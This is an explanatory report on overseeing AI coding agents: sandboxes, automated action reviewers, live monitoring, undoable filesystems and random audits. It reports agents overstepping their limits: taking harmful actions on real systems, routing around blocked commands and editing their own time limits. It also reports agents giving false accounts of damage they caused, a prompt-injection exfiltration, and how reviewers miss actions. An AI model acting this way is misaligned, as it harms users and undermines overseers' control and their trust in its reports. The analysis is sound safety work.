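Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the boundary itself, by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting, would have been much easier. Anthropic says checking every path to the internet in advance and watching the tests live would have helped.

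In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had partly changed its view. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to complete their task. One model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so when the isolation failed, little except their own judgment could stop them.

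Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure is "only one of several necessary layers of defense". The incident that OpenAI disclosed supports this conclusion. Its models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A boundary can therefore fail because someone left it open or because a capable agent finds a way through. It also offers no protection where its owner has deliberately left an opening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and took unauthorized actions online.

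A second layer of protection helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail once in 10,000 times. If a single wrong setting can disable both, they may fail together once in 100 times. A company may therefore overestimate its protection if it runs its sandbox and its network filter from the same configuration file.

These incidents weaken the claim that a company can stop watching its agents once it has set a boundary. But they are not a good argument for returning to approval of every action. Breaking into a machine was the task, so a person who believed the tests were isolated might well have approved the same actions.

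### The upkeep of tight limits

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. For example, a developer who adds a new testing service may have to allow access to its website, give the agent a credential for it and decide what the agent can upload.

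That upkeep can still take less time than approval. Suppose a company has 40 agents, each needing two permission changes a month. At 15 minutes per change, the work takes 20 hours a month. A reviewer who answers 200 requests a day at 15 seconds each spends nearly 17 hours on them over 20 working days, so two such reviewers would spend more time than the upkeep takes. Approval takes longer as agents take more actions, but upkeep takes longer only as their permissions change more often. If agents' tasks change constantly, upkeep may no longer save time.

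Maintaining these limits also takes expertise. Claude Cowork's sandbox let the agent contact Anthropic's own servers, since the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The connection went to an approved address, so the sandbox allowed it. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now advises developers that approving an address gives the agent permission to use every function available there.

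Strict isolation can also interfere with other protections. Some companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

A large company can hire people to maintain its agents' limits and test whether they hold. Someone who uses Dots or Muse at home will probably keep most of the default settings. For these users, the developer sets the limits, and it has a commercial reason to make them loose enough that the agent rarely fails at a task.

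## Letting another model check each action

Fixed limits can't distinguish a sensible action from a foolish one if they permit both. A sandbox that lets an agent delete branches in a project, for example, will let it delete either an abandoned branch or a colleague's unfinished work. An automated reviewer can compare each action with what the user asked for. Its judgment is less predictable than a fixed rule, but it doesn't get tired, and it caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

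The best-documented automated reviewer is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents it as a middle option between constant approval prompts and no checks. The announcement also recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment because the reviewer may let some risky actions through.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents did more than their users wanted. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared copy of a project. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Auto mode is mainly meant to prevent this kind of overreach, as well as mistakes about what an action will affect.

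Many actions skip the check. The agent can read and search files because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode ignores broader rules, such as the popular one that allows any command starting with "python", because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

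The remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the reviewer. A fast first filter answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass this filter run. If the filter flags an action, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first filter, so the slower check adds little computation overall.

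Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks some by name and tries to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code also blocks an action if the server that should review it gives no verdict.

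An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent. Because the second agent gets its instructions from the first, even a task the user never wanted would look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, then checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent trying to finish its task might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and the reviewer could accept that claim. Without the explanation, the reviewer has to judge the action by what it does and what the user asked for.

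At launch, Anthropic also withheld the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of web pages and files, from the reviewer because attackers can hide prompt injections there. A separate scanner checks this material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if something looks suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent, and get it to propose an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never read the attacker's text.

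Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's explanations and the results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Withholding results makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The reviewer judges the contents of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but it may not know what a script that was already on the computer contains.

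In August 2026 Anthropic described a partial remedy, in which the reviewer now receives selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Wu and colleagues go further and give their reviewer a report of a command's effects, along with shortened results from earlier steps. They tell the reviewer to treat this material as evidence and never as instructions, but that rule is itself an instruction to a model, so an attacker might still get around it.

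### Auto mode's error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

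The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. If a company's agents proposed 50,000 actions a year, 5 of them dangerous, the first filter alone would wrongly block about 4,250 actions and miss 0.33 dangerous ones in an average year. With both stages, the company would have 200 false blocks and 0.85 misses, or about 7,800 fewer false blocks for each additional miss.

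That may be a poor trade-off if a single mistake could ruin the company, since a false block usually just means the agent has to retry. But frequent false blocks would soon bring back the approval prompts. At a false block rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

Even at 0.4%, the company's reviewer would block about 200 harmless actions a year and about 4 dangerous ones, so only about 1 block in 50 would be justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, included a block and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but many of those blocks may have been unnecessary. Still, a person who checked every block would read less than one a day, instead of 200 requests.

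The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

An agent may also get more than one try. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through at least one of three versions of the same dangerous action 43% of the time if it judged each independently. It would probably judge similar actions similarly, so the real figure should be lower, but the added risk from retries is a good reason to stop an agent after repeated blocks.

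In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to sort out their calendar has not agreed to have tomorrow's job interview cancelled. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

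### Independent tests with vague requests

Two independent studies focused on this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as canceling "my stale job" in a queue that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

Some of these actions never reached the reviewer. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the data, which had the same effect. The file was in the project folder, so auto mode allowed the edit without a check. Anthropic's reason for exempting such edits is much weaker when a file controls a live system. Even when the reviewer did check actions, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

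Ji and colleagues caution that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

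Yang and colleagues also found that these rates are partly unfair to the reviewers, because a reviewer can't enforce unstated limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files from one project, while the request mentioned neither the owner nor the project.

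The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits in the request helped the agents even more. When all three ran the 128 tasks again this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The stated limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users will forget some limits. That is a reason to ask users when a request is vague, since they know whose files they meant.

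More capable reviewers did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model, and misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. A stronger Claude model reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The reviewers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's usual reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16.

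The study also found that reviewers missed more when they couldn't read the results of earlier steps. When the limits were stated, a set of models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Anthropic may still have been right to withhold the results, because Yang and colleagues did not test prompt injections hidden in them. But Anthropic's own test added the agent's explanations and the results together, so it doesn't show that the results alone did any harm.

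### Evidence from real use and outside testing

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). A model scored the sessions on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant at least 7 out of 10 for severity, a level that includes deleting records from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

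Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. The percentages also depend on how many sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. About 6 of the flagged manual sessions and about 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would come out slightly worse. Anthropic does not report the actual numbers. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the reviewer, it will overlook some of the harm that auto mode let through.

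Anthropic also describes successes at the company. In one, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the action because of the mismatch.

For a harder test, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. The overall miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

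Part of that improvement could come from tuning the reviewer to attacks Anthropic had already seen. But Apollo kept a separate set of attacks secret. On these, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on the secret set also started at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the gain seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work.

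### OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. It checks far fewer actions than auto mode because Codex already works in a sandbox and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature reviews only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as contacting a blocked website.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
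|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Requests to leave the sandbox and others that need approval |
| Information it receives | The user's messages, the agent's actions and selected facts | The user's messages, the agent's actions and visible updates, and results |
| Default reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
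| Blocks before it stops the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Neither reviewer reads the agent's private reasoning. Auto-review can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

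Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report OpenAI's own tests of a reviewing model. The model approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, which suggests a false block rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running malicious code or stealing data. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attempts to delete or tamper with data, although its researchers thought many of the missed cases were too minor to block.

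On a third test, the reviewer scored 96.1%, but the standard was much easier because objecting to any action in a run counted as a pass. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of objecting to each action would object at least once in 97% of 10-action runs.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products against prompt injections for Anthropic in July 2026.

| | Attack success rate without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
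|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code clearly did better, but its reviewer contributed little to that result because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Codex's Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so this test is better evidence that automated review works for Codex than for Claude Code. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools.

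The Codex result is already old, since Trajectory Labs used version 0.144.5. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.146.1, released on 5 August, gave Auto-review safer default settings for models with strong hacking skills. Yang and colleagues tested version 0.164.0, and *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) shows that Codex had reached 0.169.0 by 13 November. A company that relies on a published error rate should check which version the rate applies to, or run its own test.

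OpenAI does not treat Auto-review as sufficient by itself, and inside the company it requires Codex to stay in a sandbox even when Auto-review is on. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several cases in July in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files, most commonly when Codex had full access with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. Sottiaux attributed the deletions to an honest mistake by the model. Automated reviewers are supposed to catch this sort of error, but his statement doesn't show that Auto-review would have done so.

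### Could both models make the same mistake?

An agent and its reviewer often come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. Qwen Code used one model for both jobs in the versions Yang and colleagues tested. If the agent wrongly concludes that a database is only for testing and tries to delete it, a similar model may approve the deletion.

Anthropic's 89% catch rate is weak evidence against this worry, because it was measured on commands that researchers planted. The dangerous actions that matter most are the ones that come from the agent's own reasoning. If the reviewer misses half of those, a company whose agent attempts 5 a year would let through 2.5 on average, instead of the 0.55 expected at an 89% catch rate.

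Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent has a task to finish, which creates pressure to treat an approval check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer also makes it harder for one model's error to spread to the other. Both precautions are sensible, but neither helps if the two models independently misread the same request.

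Using a different model for the reviewer than for the agent might help. Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that at launch the reviewer always ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever model the user had chosen for the agent, so both were still Claude models. A reviewer from a different company would probably share fewer errors with the agent. But when Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, even the setup that best separated good actions from bad missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones when the limits were unstated. A company could compare candidate reviewers by collecting dangerous actions that its own agents had proposed and counting how many each reviewer missed.

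A second model is weaker protection against an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Hossain and colleagues point out that even without deception, several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Auto mode's reviewer might detect this because it has a record of earlier actions, but without their results it may not detect that an ordinary-looking attachment contains confidential data.

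### Who writes the reviewer's rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI write the default rules for their reviewers, and both have a commercial reason to keep interruptions infrequent. They can also change the reviewer after a customer has tested it. Anthropic has already moved auto mode's default reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5.

Customers have some control. Anthropic lets an organization list the systems it trusts, and rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval take effect before the reviewer sees the action. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's full policy, so outsiders can criticize it, and lets companies and individual users edit it. These options work well for a company with a security team, but not for individuals who keep the defaults.

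### Will people supervise less?

Anthropic said in March that people should still review high-stakes production changes themselves, because auto mode is an improvement for people who skip all checks but arguably a step backward for those who carefully approve every action. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that few people check every action that carefully.

By default, auto mode doesn't give people a chance to follow this advice, because it allows any production change the reviewer classifies as safe. Users who want to see every such change have to write a rule that forces a prompt, such as one for any command that updates the live website. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask what the user meant. This saves time, but the reviewer does worst on vague requests, so Claude may skip a question that would have prevented a mistake.

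Anthropic's Claude Code team is also trying to spend less time on review. It now aims for the least human review that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). That is a reasonable target for common errors, but it makes a change in the risk of rare disasters hard to detect. If cutting review doubled a team's risk from one disaster in ten years to one in five, the team would still have about a 90% chance of seeing none in the next six months.

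Many more people will soon depend on automated review. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It is already the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code, with some exceptions. For example, sessions start with manual approval in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

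Anthropic says its published safety data apply specifically to Claude Code. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and many can judge whether a command makes sense. Someone who asks Claude to "deal with" an awkward email may have neither advantage. The request is as vague as "clean up the PR", and the user can't take back a reply once Claude sends it.

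## Monitoring, undoing and auditing

Approval gates, sandboxes and automated reviewers all apply before an action runs. A company can also let the agent act without waiting for permission while a person watches, which is known as having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". This protects people only if someone notices a mistake in time to stop it or can reverse it afterward.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

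The best evidence on how people do this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

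Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises against laws that require approval of every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The figures are clearer evidence of a change in habit than of good oversight. Experienced users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they "don't intervene much more often". Users gave Claude missing technical context or corrected it in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt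 for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or give it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

Some of those corrections probably replace refusals users would have made at an approval prompt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study doesn't count the harmful turns that nobody interrupted, so it can't show what share of harmful turns live monitoring catches.

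A drop in interruptions is just as hard to interpret. Interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have had less to correct or been paying less attention.

People also seem to be less involved in complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

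Agents can make up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A question from the agent helps even if the user isn't watching, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

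*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes what supervision involves in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The paper divides supervision into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it as it runs, and auditing its work after it finishes.

In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The laboratory discovered the shortcut only when it examined the agent's steps. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer with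 different flies.

An auditor therefore has to check how the agent worked as well as its result, and this can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an auditor would need about half an hour to read them. Asking the agents to explain themselves is quicker but unreliable, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong.

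Good monitoring depends on knowing what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher used a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong.

But the plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code will still run without errors, and the legs in the plot will still alternate. The laboratory also examined its agents' work after each run and did not watch continuously, so the example provides little evidence about how well people monitor an agent under time pressure.

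People steering the agent had to decide how much of the method to put in the prompt. With a minimal prompt, the agent had to work out the method itself and could make wrong assumptions. A maximal prompt supplied intermediate steps and background, but the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one. Outside a test, giving the agent the solution is not a problem, but a user who has to spell out every step saves little time by delegating.

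Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies often provide only a pause button, because it is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials, and to give those people enough time to do the job. Their detailed cases come from one laboratory, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

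### The power to stop an agent

A stop button also has to work on an agent that keeps trying to finish its task. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for the AI models it develops. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of it as a failure. A model would therefore have to fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

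Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI, in which a system ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Under a rule like Microsoft's, this would count as a failure even if the experiment produced a useful result.

Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It sets a goal for training but doesn't prove that any model will comply. A stop that depends on the agent's cooperation may fail when people need it most, so a company should also be able to stop an agent from outside, by ending its program, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials. Training still helps, because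 a model that accepts shutdown is less likely to look for a way around these measures.

In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility as a principle separate from human oversight.

### When harm is faster than the observer

Even a stop button that works perfectly can't prevent damage done before someone presses it. If an agent takes *r* actions a minute and a person needs *t* minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will take *r* × *t* more actions before it stops.

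Suppose a user checks on an agent every 10 minutes. If a mistake begins at a random moment, the user will notice it after 5 minutes on average. A faulty script that deletes 100 files a minute will have deleted 500 by then.

Constantly monitoring agents would help, but they can work longer than most people can concentrate. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 1 in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

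Software can slow the harm down. If it limited the agent to 10 deletions a minute, the agent would delete 50 files during the same 5-minute delay instead of 500. It could also pause the agent after 20 deletions. Neither measure helps when a single command erases a whole drive, so a company has to block such a command in advance or be able to reverse it.

Users can't count on the agent to report the harm it causes either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but only after it had happened.

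### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

The same paper proposes a way to make more of this damage reversible. Its 290 public reports of agents misusing files date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

Skipped or uninformative approvals contributed to the harm in 105 of the 290 reports. Among the reports that showed whether the user recovered, the harm was permanent in 40%, easy to fix in 31% and fixable with substantial effort in 29%. People are more likely to report serious accidents, so the share of ordinary mistakes that are permanent is probably lower.

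The researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem for agents. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS keeps the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version and can continue working with it. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them, neither of which the agent can do.

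YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees something unexpected, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. The build command looks routine, but the component tries to change the user's settings and read the private key they use to log in to other computers. YoloFS holds back the settings change, because the user can discard it later. It blocks the read and asks the user, because nobody can undo a read. The prompt names the file the command is trying to open, which is much easier to judge than the command itself. The agent can then go back to the previous snapshot and choose a different component.

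Programmers already use version control tools such as Git to undo changes, but Git covers only selected files within a project. This is a serious gap, since 42% of the incidents and attacks involved harm outside the project. An agent can also delete Git's history.

Some earlier systems could also hold changes back, but they copied a whole file to rename it and slowed down as snapshots accumulated. YoloFS keeps a map that links each file's name to its contents, so renaming a file changes only the map. A snapshot consists of a marker in a log and copies of any files that change later.

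In tests of YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of its task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

With only eleven tasks, the true rate of self-correction on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The other 3 cases also depend on the user reading the final list of changes. One review at the end is less tiring than hundreds of prompts, but someone faced with 200 changed files may accept them all without reading them.

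Reliable undo tools also make approval less worthwhile. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss costs $10 on average. If the company can reverse the damage 95% of the time at little cost, the average loss falls to $0.50. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions would then prevent less than $0.09 of loss per request, while 30 seconds of their time costs $0.83.

### What nobody can undo

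Anthropic's autonomy study estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions on the company's developer platform were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about 8 irreversible ones, few enough for a person to read each carefully. But Claude classified the actions, and it could not always tell real ones from tests. Nearly half of the actions were software work, which is often easy to reverse, so the irreversible share is probably much higher for an agent that mainly answers email.

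The 0.8% figure covers all actions, whereas the 40% of file reports in which the harm was unrecoverable is a share of mostly accidents that people thought worth reporting, so the two figures are compatible. Whether someone can reverse an action also depends on the circumstances. For example, an overwritten file can be restored only if there is a backup.

Some actions have effects that no backup can reverse:

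| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking a password | Change the password | Whatever the thief has already copied |
| Leaking medical records | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient's knowledge of what they contain |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | Anything the recipient did after reading it |
| Paying a stranger | Ask the bank to recover the money | The loss, if the money has already gone |
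| Publishing a post | Delete it | Copies and screenshots |

Restoring a file also doesn't reverse what people did because of the agent's change. If it puts the wrong prices on a shop's website, the owner can restore the old ones in seconds but may still have to honor 300 orders placed at the wrong prices.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If an email program holds each of an agent's messages for 10 minutes, the user can still cancel one, but only if somebody looks during that time. A company still needs a limit or an approval gate for actions that are too harmful to risk.

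### Auditing a random sample

Undo helps with mistakes that someone notices. To find out how many go unnoticed, a company can check a random sample of completed actions.

If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions include no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with an audit that finds no failures. For small *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

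| Actions checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with no failures in 300 audited actions may fail far less than 1% of the time, but 300 actions are too few to show that. If the auditor finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need to audit about 475 actions to bring it below 1%.

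Random audits can readily show that failures aren't common, but they are poor at ruling out rare disasters. If a company's agents take 50,000 actions a year, a failure rate of 1% would mean 500 failures. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 5, and the company would have to check more than seven months of its agents' work to show that the rate was no higher than that.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. An auditor who looked only at final answers, for example, would have passed the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group. If the auditor catches only a share *c* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*c* × *n*). With a catch rate of 60%, 300 clean audits support a failure rate below 1.7%, not 1%. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the bound is 7.4%.

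The sample has to be random and should cover many sessions. An agent that misreads its instructions may make the same mistake 50 times in one afternoon and never again, so 300 actions from a single day reveal much less than 300 spread over several months. A company can also sample risky actions more heavily. It learns more about payments by checking 300 of them than by checking 300 actions of which only 6 are payments.

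### Earned autonomy

A company can use these audits to decide how much freedom to give an agent, an approach known as earned autonomy. Suppose an agent handles refunds and an employee approves each one at first. After 300 randomly chosen refunds under $50 have all proved correct, the company lets the agent issue refunds of that size without approval and continues to audit a sample. Even if 1% of them were wrong, the average loss would be at most $0.50 per refund. Larger refunds would need their own audit, and the company would require approval again after a serious failure.

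Many Claude Code users already do something similar when they manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. But they rely on the failures they happened to notice, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. A random audit is a better basis for trust because it also covers work that nobody had a reason to question.

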